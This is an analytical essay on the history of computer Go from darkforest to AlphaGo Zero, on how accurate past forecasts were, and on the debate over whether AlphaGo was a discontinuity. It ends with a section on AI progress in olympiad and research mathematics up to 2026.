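Facebook researchers Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu published a program called darkforest in November 2015. Its network alone played at about 1 to 2 dan amateur, the level of a good club player, and a better version soon reached 3 dan. Adding tree search produced a program that won about 90% of its games against darkforest and over 95% against Pachi, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook's AI researchers built a game-changing Go engine*. By January 2016 a later version held 5 dan on KGS, level with the best established programs. That month Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly reached 7 dan on KGS, and Brundage repeats reports that neural networks were the reason.

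Darkforest and Zen19X were rivals developed in parallel with AlphaGo, though people often list them as its precursors. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui in October 2015, but DeepMind kept the result quiet until January. Darkforest's design was close to AlphaGo's but lacked the value network. Brundage estimates that one or two people worked on Facebook's program and 15 to 20 on DeepMind's, more than on any earlier Go program. Within about a year of the December 2014 papers, at least three teams were combining deep networks with tree search, and DeepMind's large team succeeded first.

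### The matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

Fan Hui held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks and had won the European championship three years running. From 5 to 9 October 2015 he played two games a day against AlphaGo. He lost the five formal games 5–0, with an hour of thinking time per side, and the five informal games 3–2, at 30 seconds a move. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count, and the press mostly reported those.

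Lee Sedol was a much stronger opponent. The match in Seoul ran from 9 to 15 March 2016, and AlphaGo won the first three games. In the fourth, Lee's 78th move wedged a white stone between two black ones, and AlphaGo played badly after that. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that Silver, the lead researcher, cancelled the next day's outing so that the team could look for a bug. They found none, and a team member, Ioannis Antonoglou, concluded that the cause was simply Lee's ingenuity. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* attributes the failure to AlphaGo's design. The program evaluated every position afresh and could not carry a conclusion from one branch of its tree to another, so it had to find the same threat again and again. The two accounts are compatible, since a program without bugs can still have a weakness in its design.

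AlphaGo won the fifth game, finishing the match with four wins and one loss. Five games are weak evidence of how much stronger it was, since the 95% interval for its true winning rate runs from 28% to 99%. But the match showed that a program could beat one of the best players in serious play.

### What people had forecast

Hsu's 2007 forecast was the most detailed. He expected a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years, using the same brute-force search that had worked in chess. Better pruning would reduce the number of moves to try at each ply to about the fourth root of the number available, or about 4 for Go, so the search tree would grow no faster than Deep Blue's had. The program would store its assessments of groups of stones and reuse them across the tree. New chips would make it a million times faster than Deep Blue, enough to handle the heavy computation needed for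 scoring.

Hsu's forecast was right about the date but largely wrong about the method. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue and chose them with a learned network. Hsu also thought that Monte Carlo methods, which AlphaGo used, would not play "a significant role" in beating the best players.

In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in playing strength and predicted that programs would surpass the best humans in four years, which was one year too early. His forecast was this close partly because of when he made it. The handicap record fell from seven stones in July 2010 to four in March 2012, and a line through those two points reaches zero in mid-2014. A line from 2012 to early 2015 would have shown no progress.

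A 2012 book on reinforcement learning discussed Go in its chapter on the future. According to the book, tree search played best, and learning methods could hardly compete because an accurate value function was so difficult to learn. It added that methods that could learn one and still evaluate it quickly would be very interesting. The book gave no date, but it identified the missing ingredient three years before DeepMind supplied it.

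Coulom had the best credentials on the list. In the spring of 2014, after Crazy Stone had beaten a professional with a four-stone handicap, the journalist Alan Levinovitz asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz's article for Wired, which a physicist's blog reprinted at length as *The Mystery of Go* (2014), suggested that even ten years might be too optimistic. Under the reprint, a reader asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning. That was close to AlphaGo's method, but the reader then wrote that it would not match the best programs. Another commenter thought ten more years should be enough, but said it was hard to be sure because so little money went into Go research.

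In July 2014 Schaeffer and colleagues expected programs to match the grandmasters "eventually", by adding a little knowledge to random search. They did not mention deep networks. Five months later, Clark and Storkey's paper made forecasts more optimistic. MIT Technology Review ran a headline saying that neural networks would probably soon beat the strongest human players. At a conference early in 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, how long a superhuman Go program would take. Bowling said five years at most. Around the same time, according to Alex Champandard, most people at a gathering of game-AI specialists agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress; such an effort was already under way.

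The forecasts of Yamashita and Bowling come from an essay Brundage wrote after the news about Fan Hui, when good forecasts were easier to remember than bad ones. They therefore deserve a little less credit than predictions published beforehand.

After the Fan Hui result, two veterans of computer games, Jonathan Schaeffer and David Fotland, still wrongly predicted to Scientific American that Lee would win the next match. Lee recalls in *8 years later* that he expected "an easy victory". The published games dated from October, and DeepMind had five months to improve the program before it played Lee. Brundage took those improvements into account, extrapolated from the effect of extra hardware, and gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

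In the table, the error is measured against the win over Lee in March 2016.

| Forecaster | Made in | Method | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 1997 | Failure of brute force | 2097 or later | At least 81 years late |
| Hsu | 2007 | Audit of a brute-force machine | By 2017 | None, but wrong recipe |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Trend extrapolation | 2015 | 1 year early |
| Reinforcement learning book | 2012 | Review of methods | No date | Named the missing part |
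| Coulom | 2014 | Judgement | About 2024 | 8 years late |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | July 2014 | Progress of tree search | "Eventually" | Cannot be scored |
| MIT Technology Review headline | December 2014 | New network results | No date | Right direction |
| Bowling | Early 2015 | Judgement | By 2020 | None, with 4 years to spare |
| Schaeffer and Fotland | Early 2016 | Judgement | Lee wins | Wrong |
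| Brundage | March 2016 | Hardware trend and expected improvements | AlphaGo probably wins | None |
| Lee | Before the match | Judgement | Easy win for Lee | Wrong |

Yamashita's forecast had the timing exactly right if the milestone is the win over Fan Hui, who was a professional but far from a champion. Bowling's answer and the magazine headline came within weeks of the December 2014 papers, and Coulom's guess came seven months before them. There are too few forecasts to tell whether the later forecasters were better at forecasting or just better informed, though the second seems more likely.

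### Did experts think it was a decade away?

The AlphaGo paper states that a win over a professional was "previously believed to be at least a decade away". Hassabis (2026) repeats the claim in *From games to biology and beyond*, for the tenth anniversary of the Lee match, writing that AlphaGo reached the milestone ten years before many experts had thought possible.

The paper supports the statement with Schaeffer's 2000 survey of computer games, Martin Müller's 2002 survey of computer Go, and Levinovitz's article, which contains Coulom's guess. A ten-year forecast from either survey would have expired by 2012, and when Schaeffer and Müller wrote together in 2014, they gave no date. The paper's recent evidence is therefore Coulom's guess, which he gave reluctantly, and Levinovitz's view that Coulom was optimistic.

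Big Think's summary of the article turned Coulom's "maybe ten years" into a claim that experts predicted at least ten. Coulom was one expert, and ten years was his central guess, not his minimum.

Nobody seems to have surveyed the field beforehand. Brundage wrote in March 2016 that he knew of no rigorous effort to collect expert opinion on computer Go, and that he and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic before DeepMind announced anything. Coulom, a leading specialist, expected a wait of about ten years in 2014. We don't know whether most specialists agreed with him, but by early 2015 at least one well-placed researcher did not.

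### When a win became feasible

The feasibility date F for a win over a top player is the latest date in this table.

| Ingredient | Sufficient from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback signal | Always | The rules decide who has won |
| Self-play learning rule | 1992 | Published, and simple to apply |
| Tree search | 2006 | Strong amateur play soon followed |
| Computing power for training | About 2012 | Large groups were training networks on many processors |
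| Engineering effort and money | About 2012 | A large technology company could afford 20 people |
| Human games | 2014 at the latest | Several groups trained on large collections |
| Move-predicting network | 2012 to December 2014 | Deep networks first worked in image recognition |
| Value network | 2014 or 2015 | Depends on whether it needed a new idea |

Computing power was probably not the last ingredient to arrive. Assuming GPUs doubled in speed every two years, AlphaGo's training would have taken 50 GPUs about three months in 2012, which would have been expensive but possible. The program would also have run more slowly, and so played less well. Brundage thinks the same algorithms would probably not have been enough on the hardware available ten years before AlphaGo.

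The uncertain entry is the value network. It was arguably ordinary engineering, since backgammon programs had used one for two decades, the 2012 book had identified the gap, and a team with a good policy network could generate as many games as it wanted. In that case F is the date of the policy network, late 2014 at the latest and perhaps as early as 2013. A later date is also defensible, because people had been trying to learn an evaluation function for Go since 1994 and had achieved only weak play on small boards. If taking one position from each of 30 million games was a discovery, F falls in 2015, when DeepMind made it.

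The first view seems more plausible, because memorising games is a standard fault in machine learning and training on less similar examples is a standard cure. A reasonable estimate for F is therefore late 2014, with a range from 2013 to mid-2015. The win over Lee then came about 15 months after F, with a range of nine months to three years. That was ten years after Monte Carlo tree search was published.

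Zen's later games give some idea of how long the work takes when the design is already known. In August 2016, seven months after DeepMind published its design, Zen still ran without GPUs or a value network when it lost to Chou Chun-hsun with a two-stone handicap. Later that year, running on a single machine with four GPUs, it won one of three games without a handicap against Cho Chikun, another professional of the top rank. In July 2017 it played Chou again without a handicap and won both games.

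## Was AlphaGo a jump ahead of the trend?

When people cite AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol as evidence that AI can advance suddenly, they usually compare it with the steady progress of earlier Go programs, not with forecasts. Forecasters call a jump above such a trend a discontinuity and measure its size in years of progress at the earlier rate.

### How to measure a discontinuity

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group substantially updated in 2020, uses this calculation:

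D = (new value − value the trend predicted) / yearly rate of progress

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. On that trend, it would be 610 today. If a new device reaches 800, then D = (800 − 610) / 2 = 95 years. At the old rate, the rise from 600 to 800 would have taken 100 years instead of five.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years and large if it is worth more than 100. It calls one robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new value. Grace (2020), one of the study's authors, writes that she used her own judgement to decide which discontinuities were robust.

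The formula divides the improvement by the yearly rate of progress, so the same improvement equals more years of progress in a field that had been moving slowly. The rate depends on which years the forecaster uses to calculate it.

### The calculation for Go

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected several records of Go programs' strength from before AlphaGo. Most showed a gain of about one stone a year, where a stone is the difference in strength that one handicap stone offsets. Zen, for example, gained close to one amateur rank a year on the KGS server from 2009. Progress was less steady in the Ing challenge, a contest in which the year's best program played strong young players. In one year the smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from seventeen stones to thirteen, and in another three years it did not fall.

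In a September 2021 online discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, two other researchers who write about the future of AI, Paul Christiano converted handicap stones into ratings using DeepMind's figure of 230 Elo points per stone. He estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year before AlphaGo.

The table applies the formula to AlphaGo as it was in October 2015, when it beat Fan Hui. The ratings for Crazy Stone (1929) and for AlphaGo on one machine (2890) are DeepMind's. The rating of 3140 for AlphaGo on many machines follows from its expected score of 79% against Fan.

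| Measure | Starting point | Change | Yearly rate | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, one machine | March 2012 | 961 points | 200 | 1.2 |
| Elo, many machines | March 2012 | 1,211 points | 200 | 2.5 |
| Elo, many machines | March 2015 | 1,211 points | 200 | 5.5 |
| Handicap against professionals | March 2012 | 4 stones | 1 | 0.4 |
| Handicap against professionals | March 2012 | 4 stones | 1.8, the pace of 2010 to 2012 | −1.4 |
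| Handicap against professionals | March 2015 | 4 stones | 0, the pace of 2012 to 2015 | No answer |

The same program was anywhere from 1.4 years late to 5.5 years early. The Elo rows use two starting dates because it is unclear when programs reached Crazy Stone's level. DeepMind tested Crazy Stone in 2015, but the handicap record had stood at four stones since March 2012, so the best programs may have been about that strong for three years. A forecaster who used only those three years would have calculated a rate of zero, which can't be used to project a date.

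Handicaps cannot fall below zero in this record, so they don't show how much stronger than Fan the program was. Elo ratings do, but games between related programs tend to inflate them. Still, no row shows a jump of ten years or more, which AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. The Ing challenge had a jump of about three years by the same formula, although organisers changed the handicap two stones at a time, which exaggerates the jump's size.

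### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

A program can be above the trend because its methods are better or because its makers put more resources into it. Brundage argued in 2016 that one can't infer much about progress in methods from AlphaGo's result without adjusting for the hardware, data and effort behind it.

DeepMind tested AlphaGo on hardware ranging from 48 ordinary processors and one GPU to 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs. With the same algorithms, its rating rose from about 2200, amateur level, to well over 3000, professional level. It gained at least 800 points over eight doublings of the GPU count and five of the processor count, or at least 100 points per GPU doubling. In a 2013 paper, Grace found that older Go programs gained around 100 points per doubling of hardware, with smaller gains as the hardware grew.

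The version with one GPU was only about 270 points stronger than Crazy Stone, which ran on slightly fewer processors and no GPU. At the trend rate, a gain of 270 points takes 1.4 years, but 3.6 years had passed since March 2012, so this version was about two years behind the trend. The comparison slightly understates its strength, because the hardware tests allowed two seconds per move and the published comparison with other programs allowed five. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo probably did improve on earlier programs at equal hardware, but by much less than the headline comparison suggests. He proposed keeping separate records for what a small team can do with a small computer and what a large team can do with a cluster.

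Adjusting for effort supports the same conclusion. Among the leading programs of 2013, Grace lists Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi as the work of individuals or pairs, and Fuego and MoGo as the work of university groups. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20, some of whom had spent years on computer Go. The team built some Go knowledge into the search by hand and designed the training for this one game. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had got the same result by applying its existing program for learning Atari video games to Go unchanged. He also thought the large collection of games from KGS might have been essential, and that nobody would know until DeepMind tried to do without it.

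He also argued that if someone had first attempted the project ten or twenty years later with the same algorithms, faster hardware might have carried the program from amateur level to far beyond any professional in one step. The longer an overhang lasts, the larger the jump when somebody ends it, so a big discontinuity can mean only that nobody had tried before.

### Nineteen insights out of twenty

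Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that AI could become vastly more capable in a short time, interprets AlphaGo differently. He explains his view most fully in a reply to *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay in which Christiano argued that AI's effect on the world would build up over years. Christiano wrote that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one that would already transform the world almost as fast.

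In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a record of the reply and the conversation that followed, Yudkowsky calls this step invalid because an earlier system may contain 19 of the 20 critical insights without having 95% of the later system's ability. He argues that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it added very little to existing AI technology, if one counts everything it relied on, down to the basic arithmetic of neural networks. In his view, its technical precursors were real, but they would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. He also gives examples from outside AI. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost could. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew a little slower than the Flyer. He could think of no earlier company with 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its value.

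DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo with parts removed allow a rough check. Without the value network, its newest part, AlphaGo was 474 Elo points weaker and would be expected to score only about 6% against Fan Hui, the European champion. A forecaster who tracked only wins against professionals would have seen almost none from this version, then a full program as strong as Fan Hui, which is the pattern Yudkowsky describes. On the Elo scale, however, the version without the value network is about halfway between Crazy Stone and the full program, and 474 points equals 2.4 years of progress at the old pace. The value network contributed far more than a twentieth of AlphaGo's strength, but not decades of progress.

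Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes on the dispute, raises the question of whether there was also a jump inside DeepMind, and how good its second-best attempt was. The versions with parts removed suggest that a person on the team could have seen a series of improvements worth several hundred points each, while outsiders saw one announcement. A dated log of the team's prototypes would be better evidence, because the tests removed parts from a finished program and did not retrace how the team built it.

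### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. AlphaGo had needed those games to get a first move predictor good enough to guide its search. AlphaGo Zero used the search itself as the teacher:

1. A single network starts with random numbers. For any position it outputs a probability p(a) for each move a, and an estimate v of who will win.
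2. The program plays itself. Before each move it runs a tree search guided by the network, and the share of visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities π(a). Because the search has looked ahead, π is usually better than p.
3. The program chooses its moves according to π, plays to the end and records the winner as z.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), along with a small penalty that discourages extreme values. The first term pulls the estimate towards the actual winner, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search.
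5. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produce better probabilities to learn from.

If the network gives a move a 10% probability and the search spends 60% of its visits there, the next network will give that move a probability closer to 60%. The games are nearly random at first, but the rules still determine who won, which is enough to start the process. The new program was stronger than AlphaGo and also simpler, because it dropped the quick random games and the hand-built Go features. Goodhill (2017) reported that after three days of training, the new program beat an earlier version 100–0 while using less computing power.

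A score of 100–0 is too lopsided to convert into a rating difference. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives a more useful score from another match, in which the new program won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. That corresponds to a gain of about 360 Elo points, or 1.8 years of progress at the old pace. The result was published five months after the Ke Jie match.

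In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) treated AlphaGo Zero as evidence against the economist Robin Hanson's view of AI progress. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recalls that the two debated in 2008, when Hanson expected AI to arrive as the Industrial Revolution had, through many inventions that build on each other over decades. The opposite scenario, in which a single system rapidly outgrows the rest of the world, was called "foom". As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge about each subject and a market full of specialised components would keep any one system from pulling far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero improved by discarding centuries of human Go knowledge, and one laboratory built it with few special components.

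Yudkowsky also stressed that Go had gone in only two years from "nobody has come close to winning against a professional" to programs so strong that their makers were losing interest. He had expected gains this fast only from an AI that was improving itself, but AlphaGo Zero did not do this in the sense he meant, because people had designed the better method. He admitted that he had not predicted such fast gains and would have lost money betting against them.

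Go programs can fairly be said to have taken two years to reach superhuman play, counting from the match with Fan, but they took at least thirty years to get there from beginner level. Grace dates the first Go program to 1968, play better than a human beginner's to 1987 at the latest, and superhuman play to 2017.

### Christiano: jumps happen where few people were working

In the 2021 discussion, Christiano thought AlphaGo itself was unremarkable because it came about four years after the programs of 2012 and was four or five stones stronger. He attributed one of those stones to more computing power during play. AlphaGo Zero was about eight stones stronger than AlphaGo, and he initially estimated that it was five or six years ahead of the trend.

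Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked stones as the measure afterwards because they made the history look smooth. Christiano answered that he was using "stone" for a fixed number of Elo points and that the trend line had been published before AlphaGo. He then redid the sum in Elo:

- The new program was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs.
- At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress.
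- It took five years, so the program was 11 years ahead.

He subtracted at least two years for extra hardware and something for inflated ratings, which gave seven to nine, and then settled on about ten as his best guess. Both men had a point. The trend was not a product of hindsight, but changing the measure nearly doubled Christiano's own estimate. (He called the program AlphaZero, the name of a later system, but took his figures from the paper on AlphaGo Zero.)

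Ten years of progress at once is just enough to count as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. Christiano accepted this but disputed what follows from it. He wrote that rapid progress had been possible in Go because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". When many well-funded teams compete, he argued, somebody will usually have made each improvement already, so one team can't make ten years of progress at once. New inventions do advance in leaps, but they start out too weak to matter much, and an industry has formed around them by the time they are important. Aeroplanes, for example, had to become much better than the Wright Flyer before they changed anything. He regarded the atomic bomb as close to the most abrupt case in history, and even that took years and tens of billions of dollars in a country already spending heavily on weapons.

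Chess fits this account, since many people worked on it for decades and AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in its ratings. The list of one- and two-person Go teams fits it too. But it is hard to decide how broadly to define a field. Few people were working on Go programs in 2014, but many were working on neural networks. Similarly, few people were developing aeroplanes in 1903, but many were developing balloons and airships. The theory is useful to forecasters only if they define the field beforehand, because someone who defines it afterwards can describe almost any jump as having happened in a neglected field.

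### Hanson and Shah: a narrow task, and a jump in spending

Hanson's reply allowed for a jump. He argued that innovation in a single product is often lumpy, and that a small team working in secret can sometimes improve one a great deal. A nation's economy grows much more smoothly because it adds together thousands of products. A Go program resembles a single product, but an AI able to do nearly all the mental work in an economy would have a scope more like a nation's, so he expected many teams to build it out of many parts.

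Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as another simple general tool, like the standard methods for sorting a list or fitting a line to data. Those methods are superhuman at their tasks, but programmers still have to combine many of them to do anything complicated. He asked people who believed that AI was different to collect data on software projects and show that AI's gains came in larger jumps and were more general than usual.

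This is a good reason not to generalise from Go to the whole economy. It explains AlphaGo Zero less well, because that program improved by replacing a complicated combination of tools with a simple one. If that happened repeatedly in tasks less tidy than Go, Hanson's premise that broad ability requires great complexity would weaken. Go is unusually suited to such simplification because the whole board is visible and the rules decide every game.

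Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that when a team gets a better result by putting more resources into a method whose returns are already known, as he thought had happened with AlphaGo, the jump is in spending, not technology. The distinction matters for forecasting because outsiders can estimate how much money is available. Shah considered a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He put its cost at about $1 trillion, when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. The computing power used in the largest training runs was then growing so fast that this ten-thousandfold increase amounted to slightly less than four years of progress. If computing power had only doubled every year, the same increase would have amounted to 13 years of progress.

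Shah's description suits AlphaGo only in part. Hardware alone did move it from amateur to professional strength, as Brundage had pointed out. But nobody had known what returns to expect from a value network on a full-sized board, because no one had made one work. AlphaGo Zero fits less well still, since it was stronger on a smaller machine. (The smaller machine was the one it played on. Producing millions of training games took far more hardware, so spending was part of that story too.)

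### How often technologies jump

One case cannot show whether jumps are common, so AI Impacts looked for them in 38 trends across about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ten events produced a robust discontinuity equal to more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and another 53 produced smaller or less robust ones.

The group chose trends it thought likely to contain jumps, so it describes its frequencies as a loose upper bound. Large robust jumps were still rare, averaging about 0.001 per trend per year, or roughly a 1% chance per decade for each trend. Grace cautions that much of the data is unreliable and that the method involved many judgements, though she expects the broad outlines to hold.

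The choice of measure mattered as much in these cases as it does in Go. Nuclear weapons raised the energy per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but the group found no clear jump in energy per dollar. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps of more than ten years when compared with straight-line and exponential trends, but none when compared with a curve that steepens faster.

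Trends in how well a product did its main job were the smoothest. Only two of the six contained a jump of ten years or more, and neither jump was larger than a century. Among sixteen trends in other features of products, such as the size of a ship, thirteen contained a jump and eleven contained a large one. We should expect this difference if Christiano is right that people put their money into the qualities they care about most. But six trends is a small sample, and the group did not choose them at random.

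AI Impacts had not measured progress in Go when it wrote *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. The page discusses AlphaZero, which learned several board games with one method, but leaves open whether it was a discontinuity. AI Impacts thought a jump would matter more if people had already been trying to improve on the same measure, and that a single jump among many areas of AI would be little help in predicting where to expect another. The group had not been persuaded by the arguments it had seen for a jump on the way to general AI, but called the question open.

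### Watching for the missing part, or for the money

On Yudkowsky's reading, a forecaster should look at what the best system lacks. If one missing part separates a weak system from a strong one, the weak system's score gives little warning of the jump. Go offers some support for this, because the 2012 book on reinforcement learning had identified the value function as missing. But identifying a missing part doesn't show how long it will take to develop. AI Impacts adds that large jumps are rare even though inventors have found many simple and valuable ideas.

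On Christiano and Shah's view, a forecaster should look for a task that few people are working on and that a rich organisation has a reason to take up, and then estimate how far more money could push existing methods. Some game-AI specialists were already thinking this way about Go in early 2015. Signals about funding and signals about technique are hard to separate in this case, because the team with the money also made the value network work.

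Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree more sharply about fields that are already crowded and well funded, where Christiano expects fairly smooth progress and Yudkowsky thinks a jump is still quite possible. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky would not turn his view into predictions about the near future. They later bet on when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

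## Mathematics: from olympiad problems to open conjectures, 2021 to 2026

The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which secondary-school students write full proofs for six problems worth 7 points each. Christiano thought there was less than an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal score at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, though a silver or bronze would not have surprised him. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and said he would have to look into the field before deciding how much higher to go.

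Other forecasters of those years also expected slow progress. In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran a prize contest to forecast how well AI would do on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. The best model then solved about 7% of them. The contestants' median forecasts were about 13% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025, and Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. Google's language model Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, three years early. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in past forecasting contests, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%.

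### The ingredients and their dates

| Ingredient | Date | Early example |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers | By 1999 | Coq, then Isabelle, then Lean in 2015 |
| Reinforcement learning guided by tree search | 2017 | AlphaZero, in board games |
| Language models that can attempt competition problems | 2022 | Minerva |
| Written-out reasoning at answer time | 2022 | Prompts that ask a model for its intermediate steps |
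| Long reasoning at answer time | September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable mathematics | 2024 | AlphaProof and o1 |

A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can suggest plausible steps in an argument. It can also draw on some material from every branch of mathematics, which few people can do. Its suggestions are often wrong, but long reasoning lets it try an approach, find a mistake and start again before answering.

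For a problem with a known numerical answer, a program can supply the feedback by comparing the model's answer with the correct one. This works for training, but a model can get the right number by a faulty argument, and an open conjecture has no known answer to compare with.

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, removes both limits. Its checker accepts a proof only if every deduction follows from the rules of logic and from results already in its library. *Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations* (2024) dates the first published description of Lean to 2015. Volunteers then spent years writing known mathematics into a shared library, Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the Riemann zeta function to Mathlib, along with a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis,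 a statement that became important twenty months later.

Lean can automatically check every attempted proof, much as the rules of Go determined the winner of every game AlphaGo played. But it checks only the formal statement it is given, so somebody still has to make sure that statement is the one people care about.

### How AlphaProof joined them

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes the method and calls the program "AlphaZero-inspired". Its co-authors include David Silver and Aja Huang, who had helped build AlphaGo.

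In Lean, a proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which turns the current goal into simpler ones. As domrigby, in *AlphaProof Paper*, summarises the design, the program treats proving as a game in which the tactics are the moves. It works roughly like this:

1. A version of Google's language model Gemini translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. A summary of the paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, puts the output at about 80 million statements, since the model produces many versions of each problem.
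2. For each statement, a network proposes tactics and estimates how promising each unfinished proof is. A tree search like AlphaZero's explores the best options.
3. When Lean accepts a complete proof, the network trains on it, and the next round of searches can solve harder statements.

DeepMind took AlphaProof's network, its search and the loop between them from AlphaZero. In Go, self-play supplies games at the right level of difficulty, but mathematics has no opponent, so AlphaProof needed a language model to supply its problems. The search also needed a new kind of node, because a player in a game needs only one good move, while a proof may split into parts that must all be proved. For example, to prove that a formula holds for every whole number, a mathematician may prove it for 0 and then prove that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The search judges such a step by its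 harder part.

For the hardest problems the team added a further stage, described in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), in which the program generates variants of a problem it cannot solve and repeats the training loop on those alone. The lectures also claim that checking by Lean completely eliminates specious reasoning, which is true of the proofs but not of the translations. In one test, about 60% of translations were right on the first attempt. Bad translations do little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a statement that Lean can check. For the olympiad itself, people translated the problems by hand.

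At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and DeepMind's geometry program solved a fourth. Their combined score was 28 out of 42, one point short of gold, which Google DeepMind (2024) reported as a silver-medal standard. The programs exceeded the contest's time limit of nine hours over two days. The result took several days of computation, according to the AlphaProof paper as reported in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025).

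The translator was probably the last ingredient to become good enough. Lean and AlphaZero both existed by 2017, but in 2022 the best language models correctly translated only about a quarter of competition problems into formal statements. If a somewhat better model would have been enough, a silver medal became feasible in 2022 or 2023, one to two years before AlphaProof.

### Gold, and the end of FrontierMath

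In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the olympiad's six problems and scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. The olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's proofs, and former medallists marked OpenAI's. Both companies used language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the time limit. The models did not need Lean, so a forecaster who had examined only AlphaProof's ingredients would have missed this approach. The formal approach also reached the same score. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports gold-medal performance for Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean-based system.

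Yudkowsky had given AI at least twice the probability of winning gold that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted both equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. But progress was not especially sudden. AI had come within a point of gold a year earlier, and several well-funded teams then reached it at about the same time, much as Christiano expects in crowded fields.

Models soon solved most problems in harder tests too. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult problems with answers that a program can check. Leading models solved under 2% of it when it came out in November 2024. Todd (2026) joined the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel in August 2025 and reviews the forecasts he made there in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had expected models to solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was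 more optimistic than most of the panel. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims 98% on the hardest tier.

Todd blames part of his error on reading percentages as if they rose in a straight line. When scores are low, he points out, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. The usual way to allow for this is to extrapolate the log-odds of the score p:

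log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds rose from −3.9 (a score of 2%) to −0.4 (40%) over 13 months, or 0.27 a month. Nine more months at that rate would bring them to 2.0, a score of 88%. A straight line through the two percentages gives only 66%. Since the early score was below 2%, extrapolating the log-odds would have given slightly more than 88%. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in 2026, but it suggests that a careful forecaster could have predicted the saturation of FrontierMath at the start of the year.

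### From exercises to open problems

Unlike open conjectures, contest problems are guaranteed to be solvable by a clever teenager in a few hours. By late 2025, language models were solving minor open conjectures. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, lists an October 2025 proof that resolved one of the hundreds of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a solution that Johannes Schmitt credited to GPT-5, which used a technique from a different area of algebraic geometry than specialists would have tried.

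The table gives the main results and their status as of December 2026.

| Result | Announced | Claimed by | Check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad silver | July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Lean, then peer review in 2025 | Accepted |
| Olympiad gold | July 2025 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Harmonic | Human graders; Lean for Harmonic | Accepted |
| FrontierMath, 98% on hardest tier | September 2026 | OpenAI | Comparison with known answers | Nearly no problems left |
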